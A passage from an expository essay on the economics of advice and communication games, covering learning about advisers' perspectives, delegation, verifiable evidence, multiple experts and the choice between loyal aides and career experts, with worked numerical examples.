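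Suppose the receiver expects growth of 2 per cent, and a gloomy columnist always starts from −1 per cent. His evidence has a precision of 1, and he forecasts 0.5 per cent. Since his forecast is halfway between his perspective and his evidence, she can work out that the evidence pointed to 2 per cent, so his pessimistic forecast supports her view. The only noise comes from his evidence, and it is 1. A colleague has equally good evidence, and she expects him to share her outlook, but he could easily be 3 points away in either direction. With v at 1/9, the noise in his estimate is 10. The columnist is a much better source, even though she knows that they disagree.

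This depends on the columnist reporting his honest estimate. Che and Kartik's adviser can withhold evidence, so even a known difference in starting beliefs does harm. Sethi and Yildiz rule this out by assuming that sources don't choose what to say, so the only choice is whom to listen to. The investor's difficulty would also disappear if a source told her s instead of m, or told her both m and μ.

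Similarity can still help indirectly, because people may understand members of their own group better. In *Culture and Communication*, Sethi and Yildiz (2018) divide the population into two groups and let perspectives be correlated within each group but not between them. If the correlation is ρ, a person can use her own perspective to predict those of others in her group, which multiplies the variance of her beliefs about them by 1 − ρ². With a correlation of 0.8, her v (the inverse of that variance) for someone in her own group rises from 0.1 to 0.28. An insider with a precision of 2.7 is then as useful to her as an outsider with a precision of 4. Research on statistical discrimination, going back to a 1972 article by Phelps, had already used the idea that people can read members of their own group more accurately.

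The factor 1 − ρ² is the same for correlations of 0.8 and −0.8. The 2018 model considers only positive correlations, but by the same arithmetic, a source whose outlook is reliably the reverse of the receiver's would be as easy to interpret as one who reliably shares the receiver's outlook.

In *Public Disagreement*, Sethi and Yildiz (2012) studied people who publicly state their beliefs about a single question. All private information eventually comes out if their starting beliefs are correlated, but some never does if those beliefs are independent. In large groups with independent starting beliefs, communication breaks down entirely.

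### How listening creates attachment

A source's estimate also tells the investor something about its perspective. In the 2016 model she faces a new question in each period, and each source brings the same perspective to all of them. If her own evidence has precision r, hearing a source with precision π raises her v for that source by

(1 + r)/(π(1 + r + π))

With r = 1, one conversation with the economist raises v from 0.1 to 0.18. This is above 0.15, so he would serve her better than the friend the next time. But if she always asks whoever is more useful today, she keeps asking the friend and learns nothing about the economist.

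She would learn far more about the economist's outlook by asking him about something he barely understands. If π were 1, his answer would rest largely on his perspective, and v would jump to 0.77. But that answer would be nearly worthless as advice, because its noise would be 11.

The formula also implies that she learns more about a source when her own evidence is better, because she can then guess more accurately what the source must have seen. Two people who listen to the same source can therefore choose different sources later. Suppose precision ranges from 1 to 2 and v starts at 0.2 for every source. Two listeners both consult source A, who has a precision of 2. This raises v to 0.50 for the listener whose own precision is 2, and to 0.45 for the one whose precision is 1. On the next question, A's precision is only 1.42, while source B, whom neither has heard before, has a precision of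 2. The noise in B's estimate is 1.75 for both listeners. The noise in A's estimate is 1.70 for the first listener and 1.81 for the second, so the first goes back to A, the second switches to B, and from then on they learn about different sources.

### Who listens to whom in the end

The long-run outcome depends on how well people understand one another at the start. If precision varies between a and b, the critical value of v is

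**a/(b(b − a))**

In the extreme case, the threshold from the table above is the value at which a stranger with the best possible evidence is exactly as useful as a perfectly understood source with the worst possible evidence. When a is 1 and b is 2, the threshold is 0.5.

If v starts above the threshold, familiarity with one source can't permanently stop people from consulting another. Each unfamiliar source will eventually be the only one who knows much about some question, and people will consult him. Over time they come to understand every source, and they end up listening to whoever is best informed on the question at hand.

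If v starts below about 0.07, the first conversation permanently determines whom people consult. On the first question, everyone consults the person who happens to be best informed, and that person consults the second-best informed. After that, a familiar source is more useful than a stranger, even when the familiar source knows as little as possible and the stranger as much as possible. The first leader therefore keeps all his followers, however poorly informed he is on later questions.

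For v between 0.07 and 0.25, chance plays a large part. The population can split into separate groups whose members listen only to one another, even if everyone starts out alike, and any division into groups of at least two is possible. In the proof, the members of one group happen to be well informed when they first consult one of their own, so they learn a lot about him, while badly informed listeners from other groups learn less. If everyone's information is then similarly precise for long enough, each person stays with the source she knows best. Sethi and Yildiz point out that such scenarios may be very unlikely, so the result doesn't establish that this kind of segregation happens often.

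Small circles of trusted experts are a much more typical outcome. Suppose v starts at 0.3, and each person's precision on each question is either 1 or 2 with equal probability. Once the investor knows someone's perspective with a precision above 3, she will never again consult anyone she hasn't already heard, because the familiar source's noise is below 1.33 even when that source's precision is 1, while a stranger's is 1.33 even when the stranger's precision is 2. She reaches that point after at most 11 conversations with the same source. Until then, she tries a new source only when every familiar one has a precision of 1, which happens on one question in 16 with four familiar sources and one in 512 with nine.

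In 10,000 simulations of this case, people in a population of three ended up using both others 82 per cent of the time. In a population of seven, they used all six others less than 2 per cent of the time. With 15 people, the typical number of long-run experts was only about four. Sethi and Yildiz prove that the average can't exceed five, however large the population is.

In this example, neglecting other experts raises the investor's loss only slightly. With four well-understood sources, at least one is well informed on 15 questions out of 16. Her long-run loss averages 0.229, compared with 0.225 if she understood everyone and 0.258 if she had a single well-understood source. The differences are small because each source's knowledge varies independently from question to question. They would be larger if all her trusted sources tended to be ignorant about the same things.

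### When groups exist from the start

If perspectives are correlated within groups, people begin with a reason to listen to their own group. In the 2018 model, this advantage disappears in the long run if v for outsiders starts above the same threshold as before, because everyone eventually learns enough about the other group to follow the best-informed person in either group.

Below the threshold, complete separation is possible at any level of correlation and certain when the correlation is high enough. If precision is between 1 and 2 and v for outsiders starts at 0.25, it is certain above a correlation of about 0.94. Under complete separation, an outsider is never worth consulting, even on the first question.

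Between about 0.71 and 0.94, each person ends up listening either only to her own group or to whoever is best informed in either group. Nobody settles in between, because hearing one member of a group also teaches the listener about the others. From the first member she comes to know well, she learns more than half of what she could ever learn indirectly about the rest. Someone who happens to consult outsiders a few times early on may therefore end up listening to the best informed person in either group, while an otherwise identical person listens only to her own group.

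As a result, greater similarity within groups can make people less insular. Sethi and Yildiz simulated a person with ten possible sources in her own group and ten in the other, each well informed on only a tenth of the questions. When the correlation within groups was below 0.4, she ended up listening to three or four experts from the other group. That number rose to about eight at higher correlations, then fell to zero above the 0.94 cutoff. But when sources were well informed on half the questions, she listened almost exclusively to her own group at every correlation, because someone in it nearly always knew the answer.

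Group size matters for the same reason. In simulations with a group of 16 and a group of five, members of the small group sometimes came to rely disproportionately on the large group, because the only well-informed person was often in it. The minority therefore understood the majority better than the majority understood the minority.

### Experts from one's own field

The same process can lead people to consult the wrong kind of specialist. Sethi and Yildiz consider a decision maker, such as a journal editor, who faces a series of cases from two fields. She belongs to one of the fields and can consult a referee from either. She and the referees have precision b on cases in their own field and precision a on cases in the other.

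With a = 1, b = 2 and an initial v of 0.2, the editor at first sends each paper to a referee from the paper's own field. If the first four papers are all in her field, she gets to know that field's referee so well that she also sends him the next paper from the other field. His noise on that paper is 1.71, against 1.75 for the unfamiliar specialist. From then on she sends him every paper. An editor from the other field who handled the same papers would reach this point only after five papers, because her evidence is weaker and she learns less from it about how the referee judges.

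Sethi and Yildiz call this *own field bias*. They prove that if an editor becomes attached to a referee from outside her field, an editor from that referee's field who sees the same papers must also become attached to that referee. The bias arises even though referees in the two fields have equally varied perspectives and neither field's outlook is closer to the editor's.

A second effect, *large field dominance*, favours the field that produces more papers. If nine papers in ten are in field 1, the first four are all in that field about two-thirds of the time, compared with one time in 16 if the fields are equally common. Editors therefore get more practice in interpreting reports from the larger field's referees, and more often ask those referees about papers outside their field.

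### Planning ahead and learning the truth

So far, the investor has always picked the source that is most useful for the current question. If she planned ahead, she might consult the economist now to understand him later. In the earlier example, this would raise her loss on the first question by 0.032, from the 0.286 she could get with her friend to 0.318. It would then reduce her loss by 0.015 on the second question and 0.040 on the third. If she expected to ask at least three similar questions and cared enough about the later ones, she should start with the economist.

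A receiver's reason to try new experts weakens quickly as she gets to know more people, because a new expert helps only when all the familiar ones are badly informed. Sethi and Yildiz analysed forward-looking receivers in a simplified version of the model, where one conversation fully reveals a source's perspective. When initial understanding is below the threshold, these receivers also settle on a small set of experts and ignore better-informed people outside it.

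Learning the true state afterwards strengthens such attachments. The investor already knows how accurate each source's evidence is, so she doesn't need to infer it from his record or from his agreement with her. Instead, the outcome gives her a clearer view of his perspective. *Supplement to “Communication with Unknown Perspectives”* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2016) shows that if the state is revealed immediately, hearing a source raises v by 1/π, which is more than before. With precision between 1 and 2, the first leader keeps everyone if initial understanding is below about 0.12, up from about 0.07. Separate groups become less likely, though, because two people who have heard the same sources now know the same things about them.

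The attachments eventually disappear if sources revise their perspectives as they see more outcomes. All perspectives then converge on the observed average, and people again follow whoever is best informed, though this can take arbitrarily long if sources hold their initial views firmly enough. The supplement also concludes that attachment to familiar sources is stronger early on than it would be with fixed perspectives. But that conclusion relies on an equation in which sources give their evidence less weight when they are unsure of their own perspectives. Bayes' rule implies that they should give it more weight, so for a given v, a stranger's unknown perspective should matter less in the early periods.

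## When the better-informed source is still the better choice

At a gap of 0.1, a friend with four trials serves the investor better than a salesperson who knows the state exactly. This assumes that she makes the decision and the salesperson can only talk. If she lets the salesperson choose the investment, he picks x + 0.1 every time, and her loss is 0.01 instead of 0.031. The friend would then need 15 trials to do better.

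### Letting the expert decide

The receiver loses only b² if she lets the expert decide, but about b/3 if she decides using his blurred advice. When the gap b is 0.01, delegating the decision cuts her loss by a factor of 33. Dessein showed in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) that how large the conflict can be before delegation stops being worthwhile depends on how uncertain the receiver is. In the uniform example, delegation beats advice whenever advice conveys any information, and it beats deciding without help up to a gap of 0.29.

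The investor can do better still by letting the salesperson choose freely only up to a cap. The best cap is 1 − b. He reaches it whenever x is above 1 − 2b, and in those states x averages 1 − b, so the cap is the amount she would have chosen herself if she knew only that he had reached it. Her loss falls to

**b² − 4b³/3**

Holmström introduced this kind of problem in 1977. Melumad and Shibano later proved that no other list of permitted choices does better in a case like this one.

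| Gap (b) | Loss if he decides | Loss if he decides up to the cap | Trials a friend needs if he advises | … if he decides | … if he decides up to the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.042 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.029 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.0087 | 4 | 15 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 | 9 | 65 | 70 |
| 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 24 | 415 | 427 |
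| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 49 | 1,665 | 1,688 |

At a gap of 0.05, the friend needs 65 trials instead of nine, and few friends know that much. The cap matters most when the gap is large. At a gap of 0.25, the salesperson's advice is worthless, but if he decides under a cap, she does as well as she would with a friend who has two trials. Letting him decide under a cap helps her somewhat at any gap below 0.5.

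These figures overstate the value of an expert who doesn't know everything. If he has seen n trials, her loss when he decides is 1/(6(n + 2)) + b². With ten trials and a preference gap of b = 0.1, her loss is 0.0239, and she does very slightly better with a friend who has seen five trials.

Her own uncertainty also matters. If she already knows that the right share lies between 0.4 and 0.6, investing 0.5 gives her an average loss of only 0.0033. Handing the decision to a salesperson with a gap of 0.1 would triple that loss.

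### Why receivers keep the decision

A receiver can't delegate some decisions. Che and Kartik point out that the "decision" may simply be the belief an audience forms, as when a scientist addresses the public. Nobody can delegate forming their own opinion. A minister or a judge may be able to delegate a decision in practice but lack the legal right to.

A second difficulty with delegation is that the receiver has to let the decision stand. When the salesperson picks 0.6, the investor can work out that x is 0.5, and she would then like to overrule him. If he expects her to do so, his choice becomes just another message, and he can again give her only vague advice. Delegation therefore works only if she gives up control in a way she can't easily reverse, for example by signing a mandate that lets him trade on her account.

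She also needs to know roughly how large his gap is. Suppose nine salespeople in ten have a gap of 0.05 and the tenth has a gap of 0.5. Her average loss from letting one of them decide is 0.027, more than ten times what it would be if they all had a gap of 0.05.

Dessein shows that keeping a right of veto as a safeguard typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. Suppose the investor can reject the salesperson's proposal and fall back on a standard amount. When x is close to that amount, she would reject an honest proposal of x + b, because she would infer x and see that the standard amount is closer to x. So he proposes something else that she will accept, and his proposals become less informative.

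Dessein also finds cases in which the principal does best to give the decision to an intermediary. With a gap of 0.25, the investor could appoint a manager whose own gap is 0.125. The salesperson's preferences are close enough to this manager's for him to receive two-interval advice, and the investor's loss is 0.052, compared with 0.063 if the salesperson decides. In the uniform example, an intermediary improves on full delegation only if the expert's gap is above 1/6. At 0.25, the cap is better than both an intermediary and full delegation.

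None of this helps when the choice is yes or no, because following a recommendation already amounts to delegation. *Accept or Reject* reaches the same conclusion for a receiver with no information of her own. If the investor leans towards the fund, as in the example where she gains x − 0.3 from investing, letting the cautious accountant decide would reduce her average gain to 0.12, from the 0.2 she gets by ignoring him.

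### Evidence that the receiver can check

Suppose instead that the salesperson can prove the value of x to the investor, and she knows that he can. If she responded to silence by investing 0.5, he would show her any x above 0.5. Silence would then mean that x is below 0.5, and she would invest 0.25. He would now show her any x between 0.25 and 0.5 too, so she would invest even less after silence, and so on down to zero. In equilibrium she takes silence to mean that x is zero, he always shows her x, and her loss is zero whatever his gap. Grossman and Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

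With evidence like this, the friend can match the expert only if he knows x as precisely as the expert does. But the argument requires that the source can show all his evidence, which the salesperson with a thousand anecdotes and room for one could not do. The receiver must also know what evidence the source has. If the source may have none, the receiver can't tell whether he is silent because he has nothing to show or because he is hiding something.

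Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, analyse a source who holds evidence with probability p and can't prove that he has none. If he always wants the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible, he shows good evidence and hides the rest. He draws the line at the point where showing his evidence and keeping silent lead to the same estimate. When the evidence reveals x exactly and every x is equally likely, that line is

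t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

and the receiver's loss is t²/3. The table compares it with the loss from an honest source who is equally likely to have evidence.

| Chance that he has evidence | He shows it if x is above | Investor's loss | Loss if he hid nothing | Trials a friend needs to do better than him |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.057 | 0.042 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.33 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 3 |
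| 90% | 0.24 | 0.019 | 0.0083 | 7 |
| 99% | 0.09 | 0.0028 | 0.0008 | 59 |

A source who is more likely to have evidence hides less of it, because his silence looks more suspicious. Kartik and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model. A reputation for being well informed therefore makes a source more forthcoming, whereas in the anecdote model extra knowledge only gave him more to select from. Even so, a ten per cent chance that he knows nothing is enough to make a friend with seven trials the better choice.

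A smaller gap also helps the investor here. Suppose the salesperson has a gap of 0.1 and a 90 per cent chance of knowing x. The investor invests 0.32 if he is silent, and when he knows x, he stays silent only if it is between 0.12 and 0.32. He reveals x when it is below 0.12, because silence would lead her to invest more than even he wants. Her loss is 0.014. A friend needs ten trials to give her a smaller loss, compared with four when the salesperson can prove nothing.

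Proof can also be expensive, for instance if the source has to pay an auditor. Then even a source who is certain to have evidence sometimes withholds it. Suppose he wants her to invest as much as possible, and paying to prove x is as bad for him as a fall of 0.1 in her investment. He then keeps silent whenever x is below 0.2. She loses very little, because she can still infer from his silence that x is low.

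### When disagreement makes the adviser work harder

So far the source's knowledge has been fixed. If he has to find the evidence himself, how much he knows depends on how much he cares about changing the receiver's mind. Che and Kartik's case for a like-minded source, one who shares the receiver's aims and her starting estimate, assumes that his effort is fixed. When he chooses his effort, she does better with a source whose starting estimate differs at least a little from hers.

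Suppose the decision maker's starting estimate is 0 and the adviser's is μ. He can pay for a search that may turn up a signal, to which both would give a weight of ρ against their starting estimates. Before any evidence comes in, he thinks her decision is wrong by μ. Afterwards the two differ by only (1 − ρ)μ. If she could see whatever he found, his gain from finding a signal would be the resulting fall in his uncertainty plus

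μ² − (1 − ρ)²μ²

A like-minded adviser gains from searching for evidence only because it can improve the decision. An adviser who disagrees with the decision maker also expects the evidence to persuade her of his view, though she expects the opposite. If he can hide what he finds, he has a further reason to search, because she interprets silence as a sign that he is hiding evidence against his view. Che and Kartik call this the wish to avoid prejudice.

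Their conditions make it possible to calculate an example. Let the decision maker's initial uncertainty have a variance of 1, which is also her loss without advice, and let the signal's noise have a variance of 1. Finding a signal with probability p costs the adviser p²/(1 − p), a formula from one of Che and Kartik's own examples.

| Difference in starting estimates | Chance that he finds a signal | Her loss | Her loss if he worked only as hard as a like-minded adviser |
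|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 36% | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 57% | 0.82 | 0.95 |

An adviser whose initial opinion is one unit from the receiver's hides some of what he finds, which on its own would raise her loss by 0.02. But he also finds a signal twice as often, which lowers her loss by 0.07. The benefit exceeds the harm whenever the difference of opinion is small enough, because his extra effort grows with the square of the difference, while the harm from hiding grows with its cube. As the difference shrinks, he hides a narrower range of signals, and each hidden signal causes a smaller error. If the evidence is conclusive, he has no reason to hide it, and any difference of opinion is better than none.

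A difference in preferences motivates the adviser much less. The salesperson wants the investor to invest b more than is best for her, both before and after he finds evidence, so he doesn't expect the evidence to bring her closer to his ideal. If she can see what he finds, the gap gives him no extra reason to look. If he can hide it, he works somewhat harder to avoid her suspicion, but when the gap is small, the extra effort doesn't make up for what he hides. In Che and Kartik's example, a receiver is better off with such an adviser than with a like-minded one only if the gap exceeds about 1.4, twice the standard deviation of her initial uncertainty. The argument about effort is therefore a weak reason to listen to a salesperson, though it is a good reason to listen to a rival theorist.

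Differences in beliefs and preferences can also work together. An adviser who wants a high decision works harder if he believes that the evidence will support one than if he doubts it. If his preferences differ from hers by exactly (1 − ρ)μ in the opposite direction to his beliefs, he wants the same decision as she does once the evidence is in. He then reveals everything and still works harder than a like-minded adviser. In the example, an adviser whose initial belief is one unit above hers and whose preference gap is −0.5 leaves her with a loss of 0.88.

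Delegation removes much of this motivation. An adviser who makes the decision himself has nobody to persuade, and if he finds nothing he can act on his own opinion. Che and Kartik prove that when both sides can search and any evidence becomes public, delegation makes an adviser with a different opinion work less, and the decision maker does better to keep control. This goes against an influential argument by Aghion and Tirole that delegation encourages initiative. In their model, both sides agree on what to do when nobody has any evidence, so the adviser gains nothing from being in charge in that case. Che and Kartik's result also limits Dessein's, which concerns an expert who already has his information and can't prove it.

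Che and Kartik mention some reasons not to choose a very extreme adviser. If the decision maker tends to ignore evidence that surprises her, or to take it as a sign of incompetence, an adviser whose view is far from hers expects her to disregard much of what he finds, so he searches less. They also report that majority opinions of the US Supreme Court tend to be longer when more judges dissent, which suggests that disagreement can increase effort. But length is a crude measure of effort, and difficult cases may produce both long opinions and dissent.

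### Two experts who check each other

The investor could also consult a rival adviser who knows x exactly and wants her to invest 0.1 less than is good for her. Both advisers report at the same time, and she believes them if their reports match.

If the salesperson says 0.6 and the rival says 0.5, one of them is lying, and her response must not reward either for lying. Investing 0.6 would reward the salesperson for exaggerating when x is 0.5. Investing 0.5 would reward the rival for understating when x is 0.6, and any amount in between would reward both. She has to invest an amount outside the range of the two reports, either 0.7 or more, or 0.4 or less. If she would respond to this disagreement by investing 0.7, neither gains by lying, so both report the truth and her loss is zero.

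The threat is strange because investing 0.7 makes sense only if she thinks x is 0.7, and both experts have told her it is lower. She can hold this belief in equilibrium because mismatched reports never occur there, so no experience could contradict her.

Krishna and Morgan (2001), in *A Model of Expertise*, study experts who speak one after the other. A single round of advice never reveals everything the experts know. Consulting a second expert brings no benefit if both lean the same way, but always helps if they lean in opposite directions. In that case, adding a chance for rebuttal can lead them to reveal everything.

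Opposed experts also help when evidence can be checked. Suppose the salesperson wants the highest possible investment and the rival wants the lowest. Each has a 90 per cent chance of knowing x, independently of the other, and can prove x if they know it. If both are silent, the investor chooses 0.5, so the salesperson reveals any x above 0.5 that they know, and the rival reveals any x below it. The investor's loss is 0.0083, the same as with one honest source who has a 90 per cent chance of knowing x, and less than half her loss with the salesperson alone.

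This works because both sources would hold the same fact. When they hold separate pieces of evidence, Kartik and colleagues find that each reveals as much as he would alone, provided that showing evidence costs nothing. If showing it is costly, each reveals less, and the receiver can end up worse off with two sources than with one, even if the sources have opposite interests. A source who is just willing to pay for disclosure believes that his news is better than the receiver would infer from his silence. He expects the other source's evidence to move the receiver towards what he knows to be true, so he can stay silent and save the cost. If hiding evidence costs money instead, for example because of fines, each source reveals more for the same reason.

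### Decisions with more than one part

Cross-checking needs no threats if the decision has several parts. Suppose the investor must choose one amount for shares and another for bonds. A share dealer wants her to put too much into shares but agrees with her about bonds, and a bond dealer has the opposite bias. If x₁ and x₂ are the right amounts and she chooses y₁ and y₂, the share dealer's loss is

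(y₁ − x₁ − b)² + (y₂ − x₂)²

The receiver asks the share dealer only about bonds and the bond dealer only about shares. The share dealer can then affect only the second term, and he makes it zero by telling the truth. The size of his bias towards shares doesn't matter, because nothing he says changes y₁.

Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, proved that this idea works much more widely. When the decision has several dimensions and there is more than one sender, full revelation is generically possible in every state, however large the conflict of interest. The receiver can ask each expert about the combination of parts on which they agree, even if the expert is biased about every part taken separately. Two experts with different biases can usually cover the whole decision this way.

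The receiver must know the direction of each bias to ask the right question, and must be able to act on any pair of answers. An investor with limited savings may be unable to do so, because the two dealers could name amounts that add up to more than she has. Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, study receivers who face such limits and are unsure of both the direction and the size of the biases. They find that whenever an equilibrium with full revelation exists, there is also one in which small deviations lead only to small punishments.

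### When the experts are slightly wrong

The threat that kept the salesperson and his rival honest fails as soon as honest experts can disagree. If each sees x with a small error, their reports will often differ, and an investor who hears 0.6 and 0.5 would sensibly choose something like 0.55. That gives both experts a reason to slant their reports. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, point out that even a tiny amount of noise undermines arrangements that rely on such threats. They cite Battaglini's proof that, for one type of noise, two experts with opposite biases can't fully reveal a one-dimensional state.

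Ambrus and Lu show that the experts can still come very close if the range of possible states is large relative to their biases. In their method, each expert reports half of a code. For example, the range from 0 to 1 can be divided into 100 cells, each labeled with two digits so that cells sharing either digit are at least nine cells apart. One expert reports the first digit and the other reports the second. The investor learns little from either digit alone, but the two together identify the cell. An expert who lies about his digit moves her decision by at least 0.09, which is too far to benefit anyone with a gap of 0.04 or less. Her loss is 0.000008, compared with 0.013 if she relied on a single expert with a gap of 0.04. The scheme works even if both experts are biased in the same direction.

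Suppose each expert has a one per cent chance of having seen something unrelated to the state. At a gap of 0.02 the code still works, but about one decision in fifty is more or less random, and the receiver's loss rises to about 0.003. This is still half her loss when a single perfectly informed expert advises her, and it falls towards zero as such mistakes become rarer. But it is eight times her loss when she lets that expert decide, so the code beats delegation only if mistakes are much rarer.

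Small measurement errors disrupt the code more than rare blunders do. Suppose x is almost exactly 0.5, and one expert sees 0.499 while the other sees 0.501. They report digits from two neighbouring cells, and in one such arrangement the two digits together indicate a cell near 0.7. She then invests far too much, even though both experts know roughly what x is. Experts who see values close to a boundary would therefore depart from the code, which can lead experts who see other values to depart from it too. Ambrus and Lu avoid this problem by using an impartial mediator or, under more restrictive conditions, a second round of messages. They leave open how much the experts can reveal in a single round.

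These codes also require considerable coordination. Ambrus and Lu consider them more relevant to a policymaker who can propose a procedure than to how experts ordinarily talk. Adding more experts is no substitute for such codes. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (2025) finds that in its model, the receiver can't fully learn the state even from arbitrarily many senders. When Vespa and Wilson (2016) tested communication with several experts in the laboratory, full revelation occurred only in particular settings, and transmission was usually partial.

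## Choosing one advisor or several, and loyalty against competence in government

A political leader may have to choose between knowledge and shared aims, even though she can listen to both a career expert and a loyal aide. If the aide advises her too, the expert may stop being honest. Migrow and colleagues show how this happens, using the same yes-or-no trials that served as a benchmark above.

Suppose the leader must decide how far to extend a new programme. The right extent is x, a number between 0 and 1. Each trial is a pilot scheme in one town, which either works or fails. The leader has seen the result of one trial, and the expert has seen the result of another. The aide has only a noisy signal of a third result, which is correct with probability p. The aide's preference gap is smaller than the expert's, and everyone knows both gaps. The two advisors report at the same time, the leader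 can't check what they say, and consulting each has a small cost.

### Why a second voice makes the first less honest

When the expert is her only advisor, changing his report always moves her decision by 0.25. If her own pilot failed, for example, she chooses 1/4 when he reports a failure and 1/2 when he reports a success. By the overshooting test, he is honest if twice his gap is at most 0.25, so his truth-telling threshold is 0.125.

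If the leader adds a second advisor who has an equally good signal and also reports honestly, she has three trials to go on, and each report moves her by only 0.2. This makes a small exaggeration safer, so the threshold falls to 0.1 for both advisors, the same as for a single source who has seen all three trials.

If the signals differ in quality, the effect of a report also depends on what the leader learns from the others, which an advisor can't know in advance. He has to average over the possibilities, and the condition for honesty becomes

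**|b| ≤ E[Δ²] / (2E[Δ])**

Here Δ is how far an advisor's report moves the leader's decision, and E is the average given what the advisor has seen. Suppose the aide's signal matches his trial 80 per cent of the time. The expert's report moves the decision by 0.225 if the aide's report agrees with the leader's own trial and by 0.246 if it doesn't, so the expert's threshold falls from 0.125 to 0.117. The aide's report moves the decision by 0.139 if he is the only advisor, but by only 0.10 to 0.12 if the expert is also honest. His threshold therefore falls from 0.069 to 0.053.

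The table applies the formulas of Migrow and colleagues to aides of different quality. For comparison, the expert alone has a threshold of 0.125 and leaves the leader with a loss of 0.042.

| How often the aide's signal matches his trial | Aide's threshold alone | Aide's threshold alongside the expert | Expert's threshold alongside the aide | Loss with the aide alone | Loss with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
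| 60% | 0.022 | 0.017 | 0.124 | 0.055 | 0.041 |
| 80% | 0.069 | 0.053 | 0.117 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 90% | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.110 | 0.047 | 0.037 |
| 100% | 0.125 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.042 | 0.033 |

A mediocre aide has to be very loyal to be of any use, because his lies rarely push the decision further than he wants. If he is 60 per cent accurate, a gap of only 0.03 between his preferences and the receiver's is enough to stop him from reporting credibly. A competent aide can still be useful with a larger gap, but he also leaves less room for a gap between the expert's preferences and the receiver's.

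Whether the two advisors are biased in the same direction or in opposite directions makes no difference here, because they hold separate signals and neither can expose a false report by the other. In the earlier example, opposed experts could check each other's reports because both knew the same fact.

### The expert stays for as long as he is honest

Suppose the aide with 80 per cent accuracy has a gap of 0.05, and consultation costs are small enough to ignore. The leader's best choice then depends on the expert's gap as follows.

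| Expert's gap | Whom the leader should consult | Her loss | Equivalent in honest trials, including her own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.117 | Both | 0.039 | 2.3 |
| 0.117 to 0.125 | The expert alone | 0.042 | 2 |
| Above 0.125 | The aide alone | 0.051 | 1.3 |

With no advisor at all, her loss would be 0.056.

The middle row is odd because the leader drops the aide after the expert's preferences move away from hers. If she kept relying on the aide when the expert's gap was 0.12, the expert could no longer be honest, and the leader's loss would rise from 0.042 to 0.051. Even the aide would rather be left out, since his expected loss is the leader's plus a constant.

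If she only promises not to ask the aide, the expert may not believe her, just as the investor's promise not to look at more evidence isn't very credible. Sending the aide away is more convincing.

Whenever only one of the two can be honest, the leader prefers the expert, even if the aide's preferences are identical to hers. Her loss with the expert alone is the same at a gap of 0.12 as at zero, because she gets his full signal either way. Disagreement therefore does not hurt her while the expert is honest, and she turns to the aide only when the expert would not be. This is a much less flattering case for loyalty than the one in which a friend with four trials beats a salesperson who knows everything, because here the aide is just the only advisor she can still believe.

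The aide also lowers her loss by only 0.0027 when both are honest. If the burden of consulting him exceeds that, she should leave him out from the start and rely on the expert for as long as the expert is honest. If the aide's gap were 0.06 instead of 0.05, he could never be honest alongside the expert, and the first row of the table would disappear.

### How much depends on yes-or-no signals

The sharp break at 0.125 comes from giving the expert a single yes-or-no signal, which he can report only honestly or not at all. With finer signals, his advice gets worse gradually as his gap grows. In an example from Migrow and colleagues, the leader has no evidence of her own, the expert sees x to within 0.005, and the aide sees it to within 0.25. The aide's gap is again 0.05. The leader can use both advisors until the expert's gap reaches about 0.113. From there to 0.12 she does best with the expert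 alone, and beyond 0.12 she does best with the aide alone.

The order of the three stages is the same, but the last switch happens for a different reason. An expert with a gap of 0.13 could still tell her something, as a perfectly informed source can at any gap below 0.25, but the aide tells her more, even though his view of x is fifty times as coarse. This result is closer to the case of the friend and the salesperson. It also means that the yes-or-no version might suggest a rule that doesn't hold in general, which is to keep the expert as long as he says anything useful.

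Allowing the advisors to randomise has a smaller effect. In one equilibrium, the aide sometimes reports a success after seeing a failure, which makes his reports less informative and gives the expert's reports more weight. If the aide's gap is 0.05, he misreports about one failure in 17, and the leader can use both advisors up to an expert gap of 0.118 instead of 0.117.

An aide can also be less useful because he knows the same things as the leader. Suppose that half the time he has only seen her own pilot scheme, and otherwise he has a perfectly good trial of his own. If he is her only advisor, her loss is 0.050, about the same as with the aide who is right 80 per cent of the time. But his threshold is 0.1 instead of 0.069, so his aims can differ more from hers. The three stages appear in this version too.

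### Gates, Cummings and Carter

Migrow and colleagues apply the model to changes of government. A new leader inherits experienced officials, and the further her views are from her predecessor's, the further they are likely to be from those officials' views. They illustrate this with three well-known appointments, which don't test the model because nobody measured how far apart the views were.

Barack Obama campaigned against the Iraq war that George W. Bush began, but kept Bush's defence secretary, Robert Gates. In the model, this corresponds to a leader keeping an expert whose preferences differ moderately from her own. But Gates was also running the Pentagon during two wars, so Obama had good reason to want continuity there whatever he thought of Gates's advice.

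Jimmy Carter is meant to illustrate the opposite case. He came to Washington after Watergate as an outsider who distrusted the establishment, and he filled senior posts with associates from Georgia who had no experience in national politics. Under the model, this would make sense if the preferences of Washington's experts were too far from his for them to advise him honestly. He may also simply have trusted the people he knew, and his choices are consistent with both explanations.

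The third example is Boris Johnson's choice of Dominic Cummings, an architect of the campaign to leave the European Union, as his most senior advisor. Migrow and colleagues argue that Cummings kept others from giving honest advice and that Johnson would have done better without him. They wrongly describe Cummings as having no policy experience; he had earlier been a special adviser at the Department for Education. The example also fits the model only if the civil service's gap over Brexit lay in the middle range. If it was larger, the model implies that Johnson should have relied on Cummings alone. They also cite Cummings's dismissal of an aide to the finance minister. Fear of dismissal can silence people, but that mechanism differs from the model's, in which advisors stop being honest because each report moves the leader less.

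### When the expert keeps his politics to himself

Career officials often conceal their political views, so a new leader may not know how large an expert's preference gap is. Suppose the gap is 0.05, the same as the aide's, with probability q, and larger otherwise.

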